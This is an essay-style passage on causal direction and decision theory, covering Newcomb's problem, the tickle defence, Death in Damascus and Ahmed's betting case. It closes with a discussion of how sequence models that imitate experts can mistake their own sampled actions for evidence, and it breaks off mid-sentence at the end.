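Recording when events happen helps, if we assume that effects don't come before their causes. But a barometer can fall hours before a storm without causing it. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) stresses that more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and data on a million more students would only confirm the correlation. To find out whether struggling students should work less, we need background knowledge, or data from interventions or from situations that resemble experiments.

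Researchers therefore have to assume something extra to infer a causal direction from two variables. They often assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 1 if a coin lands heads. From X to Y, the noise is the same coin toss whatever the roll. Going backwards, if Y is 1 then X is certainly 1, but if Y is 4 then X could be 3 or 4. The uncertainty about X depends on Y, so X can't be a function of Y plus independent noise, and only the true direction fits the assumption. This method fails in some cases, notably when the relationship is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow bell curves.

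Another assumption is that the process that produces the cause and the process that turns it into the effect are separate, and can change separately. Suppose a stormier climate raises the share of low-pressure days from 30% to 60%, while pressure affects storms as before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(low pressure) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(storm given low pressure) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(storm given other pressure) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
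| P(storm) | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| P(low pressure given storm) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| P(low pressure given no storm) | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Describing the change from cause to effect requires altering only one of three numbers, while describing it from effect to cause requires altering all three.

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of a child who puts a ball on a sloping track, where two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher, which changes the starting positions but not how they affect speed. Moving the barriers does the opposite. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping the inference from speed to starting position the same, somebody would have to change both the child's behaviour and the equipment, and match the two changes exactly.

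In other work, Janzing and colleagues connect this principle with thermodynamics. When a gas starts in one corner of a box, its starting state is unrelated to the laws that govern how particles collide, but its later state is related to them, because reversing every velocity would make the particles return to the corner under the same laws. Assuming that starting states contain no information about the laws leads to something like the ordinary arrow of entropy. It also supports the idea that causes are independent of the mechanisms that act on them, which is close to what a third-arrow theorist wants. But "starting" already refers to one end of the process, so the assumption builds in a direction of time, much as the Past Hypothesis does.

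### Which variables are there?

These methods all begin with a list of variables. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks the results depend on the choice of list more than people acknowledge. His *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts instead with a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable definable on it.

Suppose each outcome is a pair of bits with these probabilities:

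| First bit X | Second bit Y | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | no | 9% |

The bits X and Y are correlated, and Pearl's method for observational data shows only that one causes the other or that they have a common cause. Let V be whether the bits differ. They differ 90% of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so V is independent of X. But V is not independent of Y, because the bits differ about 99% of the time when Y is 0 and only half the time when Y is 1.

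Garrabrant's method implies that X comes before Y. It represents the outcomes as combinations of independent factors, and the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that settles its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. The argument then takes a few lines:

- X and V are independent, so their histories share no factors.
- Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, so every factor in X's history belongs to Y's history or V's.
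- None of them belongs to V's, so they all belong to Y's.
- By the same reasoning with X and V exchanged, all of V's factors belong to Y's history too.
- V isn't constant, so it has at least one factor, and X doesn't share it. Y's history therefore contains all of X's and something more.

A noisy telephone line would produce data like this. X is the bit somebody sends, V indicates whether the line flips it, and Y is the bit that arrives.

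But a program can also produce the same table by first setting Y to 1 with probability 18%, then setting X to 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1 and 81/82 if Y is 0. Almost any small change to these numbers would make X and V dependent, so the method rules out this possibility as a coincidence, which is the faithfulness assumption again. Rohin Shah, who summarized the method in the *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that it also fails when the sender's bits are 0 and 1 equally often, because the received bits are then 0 and 1 equally often too, and V is independent of each.

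The conclusion also depends on including V among the variables. In the slides *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant calls it "cheating" to start from a given collection of variables, because this stops people from asking whether X is independent of V. He compares X and V to ordinary concepts such as number and colour, and Y to "grue" and "bleen", artificial colour words that philosophers use as examples of bad concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. The independence of number and colour suggests that they are more basic variables than whether the symbol is "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1).

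This makes it less clear that the method finds causes. When V describes a real fault on the line, it makes sense to say that V and X came before Y. If the bits are two features of one object, "before" may mean only that one description is simpler than another. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview by Filan, Garrabrant says there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content". A third-arrow theorist who wants causal direction to be a physical fact will need more than information content.

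Still, a learner that sees only pixels has to find its own variables, and some of these will be functions of others. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows why causal graphs handle such variables badly. A gas's temperature depends entirely on the energies of its particles, and a thermometer reading is the temperature plus some noise. If we know either the temperature or the energies, learning the other doesn't help us predict the reading. No causal graph has exactly these independences, but a model built from independent factors can represent them.

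### The urn

Janzing and Garrido Mejia think that in some cases causal direction isn't settled until we specify the available actions. They define causal structure using a set of elementary actions. Roughly, X causes Y if every action in the set either changes X while preserving how Y depends on X, or leaves X alone and changes how Y depends on it.

Their example is an urn of red and blue balls. A player can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, which changes both numbers. The player can also add or remove a red ball, which changes only the number of red balls. So by the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones, even though the swaps are the same.

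The result can be strange. If the balls represent molecules and the swaps represent a reversible reaction that turns red molecules into blue ones, the reaction's product causes its raw material.

This seems to support perspectivalism, but I don't think it supports Price's version, because the direction depends on what a player can do and not on her orientation in time. The direction doesn't require a player either. If coin tosses control the swaps and the additions independently, the number of blue balls reflects one source of randomness and the number of red balls reflects two, much as the received bit did on the telephone line. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that a standard statistical method, which looks for independent noise, would find the same direction from the counts. A learner that never acts could use this method too.

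Averages are a better case for the perspectivalist. Suppose that advertising determines sales in a company's first office, while sales determine the advertising budget in its second. A manager who can act only in the first office will find that changing average advertising changes average sales. One who can act only in the second will find the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction between the two averages isn't a property of the system alone. However, if the managers looked at the offices separately, they would agree on the causal direction in each.

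It is hard to decide which actions the definition should treat as elementary. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), which develops a related account, notes that a graph can fail to be valid if the stock of actions includes some that change several variables at once. It also suggests that the definition may be too restrictive.

### Reading backwards

Language models are the largest passive learners built so far, which makes them a natural place to look for a learned direction. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of models on the same text, one to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and the other to predict the previous one. In theory, the two should do equally well, because multiplying together each token's probability given the tokens already read yields the same probability for the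 whole passage in either direction.

The forward models did slightly better. With 405 million parameters and passages of 256 tokens, these were the final losses, where lower is better:

| | Forward | Backward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

In English, predicting the next token is like choosing among 17.8 equally likely tokens, compared with 18.2 for predicting the previous token. The researchers found this small forward advantage in all eight languages they tried. It was larger for longer passages and much smaller for very small models.

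They attribute the gap to a difference in computational difficulty. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. A text that gives the primes and then the product is therefore easier to predict forwards than backwards, although somebody with unlimited computing power would find both directions equally easy.

This resembles the die example, where one direction allowed a simpler account than the other. The experiment shows that text has a direction, but this is weak evidence about causes because the direction of a text needn't match that of the events it describes. Writers often put effects first, as in a news story that opens with a fire and mentions the spark in its fourth paragraph.

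*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective itself is blind to this direction. It measures the asymmetry of text by comparing the probability of each passage with the probability of the same passage reversed:

A = lim (1/n) D(P ‖ Pᴿ).

Here P is the distribution of passages of length n, Pᴿ is the distribution of reversed passages, and D measures how different they are. A is zero only if, in the long run, nobody could tell forward text from backward text. Yet the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions, however large A is.

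A sequence that repeats A, B, C forever is perfectly predictable forwards and backwards, yet it has a direction, since anyone can tell ABCABC from CBACBA. A model gets no extra reward in training for learning a sequence that has a direction. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a model that has learned the sequence still knows that B follows A. However, it hasn't learned whether A *causes* B.

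### Watching experiments

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond association, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data isn't always observational, because it can include reports of experiments that others ran.

The researchers tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best action to maximize a particular variable. A neural network learned only by copying records of the expert. In its training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where E depended mostly on D.

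The learner earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Chinchilla had to change objects and observe the results to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could succeed when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Chinchilla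 is now an old model, and the result matters mainly because it shows that even a model trained only to predict text could pick up a strategy for experimenting.

These learners had a big advantage over Dummett's trees, because their training data contained interventions made by somebody else. Copying the expert taught the network how to find out which variables influence which, but it still had to run the experiments itself, which Dummett's trees can't do. In a follow-up test, Lampinen and colleagues found that the network needed to intervene in a new system and that just observing it wasn't enough.

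## Can a choice be evidence about the past?

The perspectivalist argument assumes that a person learns nothing new about the past from her own choice. But she apparently does in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A woman faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box contains $1,000. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday somebody who is very good at predicting such choices put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this.

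Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values the two options at

one box: p × $1,000,000,

both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

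Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the money is either already in the box or not. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, then taking only that box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever q is.

Two-boxers say it makes no sense to choose one box to get the million, because the choice can't affect what the predictor did yesterday. Price and Weslake observe that the question Hume faced about the lottery arises here too. Whatever "effect" means, why should the chooser care whether the million is an effect of her choice, if choosing one box makes it nearly certain that she will find it? David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked" and had no argument that he expected to persuade one-boxers.

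The question is harder for the two-boxer than it was for Hume. Nobody can name an act today that would be evidence of having won yesterday's lottery, so Hume only had to explain why there isn't one. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence of a past outcome the agent wants, and the two-boxer has to explain why she shouldn't take one box for that reason. Price and Weslake add that she must explain both the direction of causation and why people's acts are so rarely evidence for past outcomes they care about. The one-boxer hopes to need only the second explanation.

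### The smoking gene

More realistic versions replace the predictor with a common cause. Suppose that a gene causes cancer and also gives people a craving for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. One person in five has the gene. The craving occurs in 90% of carriers and 10% of others. People smoke with probability 95% if they have the craving and 5% if they don't. (These numbers are invented.) Then

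P(smoke | gene) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

P(smoke | no gene) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14,

and Bayes' theorem gives

P(gene | smoke) = 0.172/0.284 ≈ 0.61,

P(gene | abstain) = 0.028/0.716 ≈ 0.04.

On these figures, EDT seems to imply that someone who would enjoy a cigarette should abstain because abstaining would be good news about her genes. This is silly, since abstaining doesn't remove a gene, and Cartwright used a similar case to argue that good strategies have to be based on causes.

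But the smoker knows something that the figures leave out. Before she decides, she notices that she wants a cigarette. That alone raises the probability that she has the gene to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Since the gene influences smoking only through the craving, her decision then adds nothing:

P(gene | craving, smoke) = P(gene | craving, abstain) ≈ 0.69.

Once she notices the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence of bad news, so EDT also recommends smoking if she enjoys it. If she notices that she has no craving, the probability is about 3% whether or not she smokes. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because the craving is a sort of tickle that she can feel.

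The defence fails if she can't feel the tickle, or if the tickle isn't the only link between the gene and smoking. Suppose the gene also affects how people respond to the craving, so that among people with the craving, 99% of carriers smoke but only 80% of non-carriers do. A woman who has noticed her craving now has a 74% chance of carrying the gene if she smokes and a 10% chance if she abstains. The defence would then work only if she also noticed this second influence, and she has no time to notice it if it acts on the last step of her decision.

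Price and Weslake think such cases are far-fetched, because they require statistics about people just like the agent who have faced exactly her choice. Newcomb's problem includes something similar by stipulation. The predictor is reliable whatever the agent notices about herself, so noticing a feeling doesn't stop her choice from being evidence about the prediction.

### Deciding for the sake of the past

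In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes builds an account of causation on this idea. She proposes that A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's decision to do A for the sake of B, made in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper if deciding on an act is good evidence that the agent will do it, and if her other evidence leaves open both what she will decide and whether B is the case.

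Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain, so her decision to take it is normally a sign of rain. Now suppose she decides to take it *in order for it to be raining*. If she has looked out of the window, she already knows the weather and has nothing to deliberate about. If she hasn't looked, there is no reason to expect her decision to match the weather, because seeing the rain was what connected the two. Her housemate Tod should not treat her decision as a sign of rain either. This last claim goes further than Ramsey, who thought other people could still treat a person's choice as a sign of the past, and it is how Fernandes keeps causation from depending on one person's point of view.

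Decisions remain evidence about the future because no deliberation comes between a decision and its later results. So the asymmetry depends on people deliberating before they decide, which she explains by memory. People can't deliberate about a decision they remember making, because deliberation requires not knowing what they will decide, and they have nothing like memories of the future.

The smoker's craving is a slight problem for this account. It leaves a 31% chance that she doesn't have the gene, so she can still deliberate properly about smoking for the sake of not having it. Fernandes replies that the smoker's decision doesn't settle whether she has the gene, and Fernandes's definition requires a cause to settle its effect. She also considers a version of the account that allows probabilistic causes, and points out that the craving is already as much evidence of the gene as the decision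 is.

Another objection is that people often don't recognize their own motives. Fernandes answers that a motive counts as part of a person's evidence if she could become aware of it, even if she draws no conclusion from it. This protects the account of causation, which concerns what the evidence supports. But it doesn't help an actual smoker who is unaware of her craving, because she still has to work with the probabilities of 61% and 4%.

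Fernandes accepts that Newcomb's problem is an exception, and finds it plausible that causation runs backwards in this case. If so, CDT also recommends taking one box, and the conflict disappears. Two-boxers will say that this is not what they mean by "cause".

### Arrows from statistics

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, extends the reasoning from a single craving to a whole causal graph. His *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* argues that to someone who follows EDT, the statistical relationships a graph implies are "the whole story about causality", or at least all that matters for decisions.

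Suppose that X is an act, Y is any outcome, and Z is everything that feeds directly into the choice of X. If the graph is right, then

P(Y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z).

Once we know all the inputs to the choice X, X can be connected with Y only through X's own effects, so we learn as much about Y from seeing X as from setting it from outside. In the smoking example, the input is the craving, Z. An evidential reasoner who knows her own inputs will therefore make the same choice as a causal reasoner with the same graph, without using the word "cause".

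One critic replied that statistical graphs and causal graphs are different kinds of object. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply exactly the same independences, though they disagree about what would happen if somebody changed A. The answer is that a reasoner also has beliefs about her own decision, and these tell the two chains apart:

decision → A → B → C

decision → A ← B ← C

The decision is correlated with C in the first graph but not in the second. Similarly, if records show that the pressure was no different from usual on days when somebody decided to push the barometer needle down, they are evidence for the graph in which pressure drives the barometer.

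This answers the critic's example, provided that the decisions behave like an outside input. If low pressure makes the person's knee ache and she pushes the needle whenever it aches, she will get the right answer only if she takes the knee into account. Christiano's argument explains why someone with enough statistics, including statistics about her own choices, needs no separate knowledge of causes. A person facing a new kind of decision has no such statistics, and may have to guess them from what she already believes about causes.

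### An appointment with Death

Price and Weslake's Death in Damascus story adapts one that Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. In the original, a traveller must choose between Aleppo and Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, is already waiting in the city where he expects her to go.

Suppose that his predictions are perfect, that living is worth 1 and dying 0, and that a is the traveller's own probability of going to Aleppo. Death is then in Aleppo with probability a. CDT values the two cities at

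Aleppo: 1 − a,

Damascus: a.

If she is 70% confident that she will go to Aleppo, CDT values Damascus at 0.7 and Aleppo at 0.3. As she starts to favour Damascus, her confidence that she will go to Aleppo falls, and Aleppo looks better. EDT values both cities at zero. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, regards the instability as a fault in CDT but thinks the theory is right that, whichever city she goes to, she would have lived if she had gone to the other.

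Price and Weslake's version has no predictor. Because the meeting at noon is certain and Death has already set out, the traveller believes:

Either I stay in Aleppo, or Death is already on his way to Damascus.

She doesn't know which half is true, and she can make the first half true or false. People otherwise almost never have this kind of belief about an earlier outcome. Her choice is evidence about Death's departure because both have to fit the same later event, so she can reason forward from her choice to noon and then back to Death's departure that morning.

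The example works only because she can't find out where Death is heading. If a friend on the Damascus road could recognize him and phone her, she could go elsewhere, and the meeting would no longer be certain. This agrees with Price's rule that a deliberator must treat as fixed whatever she could learn before choosing.

### Can she predict her own choice?

CDT's verdict in the original story depends on a, the probability the traveller assigns to her own act. Some philosophers deny that she can have such a probability while she is making up her mind. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi argues that nobody can coherently predict what they will do while deciding what to do.

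Ramsey measured a person's confidence by the bets she would accept. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that this method can't measure her confidence in an act she is still considering, because a bet on her own choice is just an extra reward for choosing one way. If somebody offers a hotel guest $50 to order toast, she may well order it, but that shows only that she wants the $50.

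In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. He objects that gaps in an agent's probabilities for his own choices would spread to his probabilities for other events. For example, a man deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign a probability to someone's choice when she couldn't, since she usually has better evidence about her own intentions than they do.

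Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are harmless and familiar. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is 75% sure would be misleading, because her opinion is still changing.

They explain why onlookers can do what the agent can't by drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. A person who wonders whether she believes it is raining considers the weather rather than her own mind. Similarly, if she asks what she is going to do, she considers what *to* do and answers by deciding. She could think about herself as a psychologist would, but then she would have stopped deliberating.

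The decision theorist James Joyce appears to disagree. On his account, a deliberator becomes more confident that she will do something as the act comes to look better, and this confidence is justified because it tends to make itself true. But he also thinks that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, and that a deliberator may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief. In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) argues that Joyce's theory faces counterexamples and ends up relying on an unexplained ability to believe at will.

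Resolving this dispute would not settle whether a choice is evidence about the past. Ramsey noted that a person can have a degree of belief in one proposition *given* a second without having any degree of belief in the second. The woman with the two boxes may not assign any probability to taking one box and still be 99% sure that the million is there if she does.

### News from the future

Gallow defends two-boxing with a case about foreknowledge, by which he means knowledge caused by future events. On Christmas Eve, two presents are under the tree, one for a girl and one for her sister. One present contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The girl has a sticker that she can put on either present. A reliable oracle tells her that whichever present she puts it on will turn out to contain the toy.

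Putting the sticker on her own present would be excellent evidence that the toy is hers, so EDT implies that she should do it. A theory by Christopher Hitchcock has the same implication. In his theory, the agent works out what each act would cause before taking the oracle's news into account. If the toy is worth 1 and the coal 0, putting the sticker on her own present has a value of 1 under Hitchcock's theory, and putting it on her sister's has a value of 0.

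Gallow says it makes no difference where she puts the sticker, because Santa has already packed the presents. He thinks people feel otherwise because they confuse control over what to believe with control over what is true. To dispel the illusion, he suggests imagining how the decision looks to somebody who can see inside the presents. If the sister offers to pay $90 to put the sticker on hers, this observer will think she is wasting her money, whether he sees a toy or coal.

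A one-boxer can agree that someone who could see into the boxes should take both and still reject this test, because the observer has information that the person choosing lacks. People who take both boxes, as the observer would advise, nearly always get only $1,000. The test vividly illustrates the standard CDT uses to judge choices, but it gives no independent reason to adopt that standard.

Gallow is more persuasive about the opposite mistake. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He still has reason to buy the armour, because if he does, it will very probably be what saves him. EDT implies that he should keep his money, since he expects to live either way. But he knows only that he will survive, not that he would survive whatever he did.

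CDT gives unstable advice here. If his life is worth 10, his savings are worth 1, and b is his probability of buying the armour, buying has a value of 9 + b and not buying has a value of 11 − 9b. So he should buy only if he is more than 20% confident that he will. Gallow doesn't defend this, but points out that ordinary predictions produce the same instability, so foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT.

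### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed's objection to CDT needs no predictor and no oracle, only determinism. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a woman called Suzie believes that she is free to take either of two bets, and also that at every past time something already determined which one she would take. Both bets are on the proposition P, that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Suppose that they pay as follows:

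| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because P concerns the past, which Suzie can't affect, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* objects in its abstract that CDT prefers a bet she is certain to lose to one she is certain to win.

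The tickle defence cannot help the causalist here. However much Suzie notices about her motives, taking Bet 2 still implies that P is true, because P is about whatever caused her choice.

Some causalists reply by changing what they hold fixed when they ask what would have happened. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains the difficulty with the standard theory of counterfactuals, which implies that if Suzie had chosen differently in a world with deterministic laws, either something would have violated those laws or the distant past would have been different.

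Cian Dorr argues that if a person had chosen differently, the past would have been different. As Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals gives the advice Ahmed wants. It does so by making the remote past depend non-causally on Suzie's choice. A one-boxer may then ask why only causal dependence should count in Newcomb's problem.

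Lewis preferred small violations of the laws, but these cause a different problem. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga imagines somebody who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident in a certain deterministic theory. She must answer yes or no when asked whether the theory is true. Suppose it is true and she is going to say yes. Had she said no, a small miracle would have made the theory false, so "no" would also have been true. If she is going to say no, then by the same reasoning "yes" would have been false too. So if the theory is true, her answer doesn't affect whether she speaks the truth, and if it is false, she does better to say no. Under CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals, she should therefore deny a theory that she may be 99% sure of.

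As Fusco states Elga's challenge, no way of supposing that an agent acts differently will both give the right answer about the theory and recommend taking two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on that theory's laws.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the standard treatment of counterfactuals rather than to CDT, and suggests adding impossible worlds to that treatment. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) wants to say that if Suzie had chosen differently, both the laws would have held and the initial conditions would have been the same. This is surprising, because under determinism those laws and conditions together imply her actual choice. This view lets the honest speaker affirm her theory, since the theory would be true whatever she said. It seems less helpful to Suzie, because holding the past fixed made Bet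 1 look better.

Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a rule meant to handle both kinds of case, on which an agent should evaluate each act by assuming that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. If Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and the bet loses, whereas if Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and the bet wins. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, a full box is compatible with either choice, so the assumption gives her no evidence about whether the box is full, and she should still take both boxes. The rule gives causalists the verdicts they want, but only by treating an act as evidence about the past whenever the past would otherwise rule it out.

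### When the asymmetry holds

Let K be everything the agent is aware of when she decides. Her choice tells her nothing new about a past event if

P(past event | act, K) = P(past event | K).

For most past events that people care about, this is true or very nearly true. Yesterday's lottery has no influence on whether the ticket holder whistles, and when the past does influence a choice, it is usually through things the person can see, remember or feel. Nor is she guaranteed to be at a particular place at a particular future time.

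The equation fails for a smoker whose gene influences her without her noticing, for a traveller who is certain to meet Death, and for anyone facing a predictor whose accuracy doesn't depend on what she knows about herself. It would also fail if the predictor had run an exact copy of her reasoning. If determinism is true, it fails for every choice, because a different choice would imply a past that differed at least in microscopic detail. Normally nobody cares which of these pasts is the real one, but Suzie does because she has bet money on it.

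So the perspectivalist's assumption is a very good approximation, but it isn't a logical truth, and deliberating doesn't guarantee it. Its accuracy depends on how well agents know their own motives and how rarely anything else in the world correlates with their decisions in a way they can't detect.

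## Why do sequence models mistake their own actions for evidence?

A person usually learns nothing new about the past from her own choice, because she can already see or feel whatever led her to it. But programs that learn to act by copying records of other people's actions may pick an action more or less at random and then mistakenly treat it as if somebody better informed had picked it.

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items so far. Language models are the best-known kind. Suppose that the series records an expert at work, with her actions A and observations O taking turns:

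A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂, …

After training on enough records, the model can give the probability of each action the expert might take next. To turn it into an agent, we sample an action from these probabilities, carry it out, add the action and what happens next to the record, and have the model predict again. A chatbot writes a reply in much the same way, sampling one token at a time and using each as input for the next.

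*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this procedure can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. In this failure, called self-delusion, the model treats an action it generated as evidence about hidden facts. The paper is the main source for the idea, although it credits Ortega and Daniel Braun with first pointing out the problem in 2010.

### Two doors

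Ortega and colleagues use an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In a version with doors, the prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. An expert knows where it is and opens the correct door 90% of the time. The records show which door she opened and what she found, but not what she knew.

A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens each door half the time, and that 90% of the time the prize is behind the door she opens.

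Now the model plays. It has no information about where the prize is, so it draws a door at random and gets "left". In the records that begin with "left", the prize was behind the left door nine times out of ten, so the model assigns probability 0.9 to that door. The true probability is 0.5. If the model had drawn "right", it would have assigned 0.9 to the right door.

Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o what the agent then observes. Conditioning on the action gives

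P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Treating the action as an intervention, written with Pearl's "do", gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The rules differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would have acted this way. Before the door opens there is no observation, so the last factor drops out of both:

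P(prize left | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

P(prize left | do(left)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The first answer is right for someone watching the expert, because the prize's position influenced the expert's choice. It didn't influence the action the model sampled, so the model can learn about the prize only from what happens after it acts.

Leaving out the factor is correct only if the prize was placed before the door was chosen. Suppose the expert picks a door and a stagehand then puts the prize behind it 90% of the time. The records would look the same, but a model playing with this stagehand would be right to expect the prize behind the door it picks with probability 0.9. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about their boxes. The records don't show the direction of causation, just as the weather records didn't show whether pressure drives the barometer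 or the reverse.

As with the farmer and the barometer, evidential decision theory isn't to blame, because the 0.9 describes only doors that the expert opened.

### How the error grows

Suppose the game now has several rounds. The prize stays where it is, nobody sees it until the end, and each of the expert's choices is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After drawing "left" once, the model draws it again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two lefts, the model's probability that the prize is on the left is 81/82, or about 0.988, and after three it is about 0.999, even though the model has received no information about the prize.

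Feedback along the way doesn't necessarily help. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, or "arms". The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates her without this knowledge, and conditions on its own pulls, multiplies the odds that the arm it has just pulled is the best, compared with any other arm, by

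0.6/0.1 = 6.

A payout multiplies the odds by a further 3, and a failure divides them by 3. Even after a failure, the odds are twice what they were before the pull, so the model becomes more confident in whatever it does, whether or not it works.

In the first of three runs, the conditioning model pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20, although it paid out only five times. In another run it chose a different bad arm 14 times, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When the researchers treated past pulls as interventions, the model explored more, and in all three runs it chose the best arm for eight or nine of the last ten pulls.

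The intervening model in effect samples a guess about the best arm from its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, converges on the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. Conventional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, also avoids the error, because it uses an action only to select which outcomes to expect.

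### Asking the expert what she would have done

A program needs a causal model that includes the hidden facts to leave out the right factor. A network trained on raw records has no such model, so Ortega and colleagues propose using two signals to build the correction into its training.

Factual teaching covers observations. The model predicts what will happen, and training corrects it by what does happen. Counterfactual teaching covers actions. The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what she would have done at this point, and the model incurs a loss of

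−log P(expert's action).

However, the episode continues from the model's action, not the expert's answer. In the door game, the model opens the left door without knowing where the prize is, so in these episodes the prize is there only half the time. Training therefore lowers the model's expectation of finding it there from 0.9 to 0.5. The model needs no list of hidden facts, because its ignorance already makes its action independent of the prize's location.

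This method requires the expert to be available throughout training. With records alone, it fails as soon as the model draws "left" where the recorded expert opened the right door, because the record doesn't show what would have happened after opening the left one. Switching to a record that starts with "left" doesn't work either, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that record. Adding more records doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from records alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

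*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) makes some assumptions of this kind. It divides the hidden factors into those the expert could see and noise she couldn't, and assumes that noise at widely separated times is independent. This is reasonable for some machines and markets, but it is hard to imagine a comparable list of everything that people writing on the web knew and didn't write down.

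### When the records are safe

The error disappears if the recorded actions depended on nothing hidden from the model. In that case, given the history h that the model can see,

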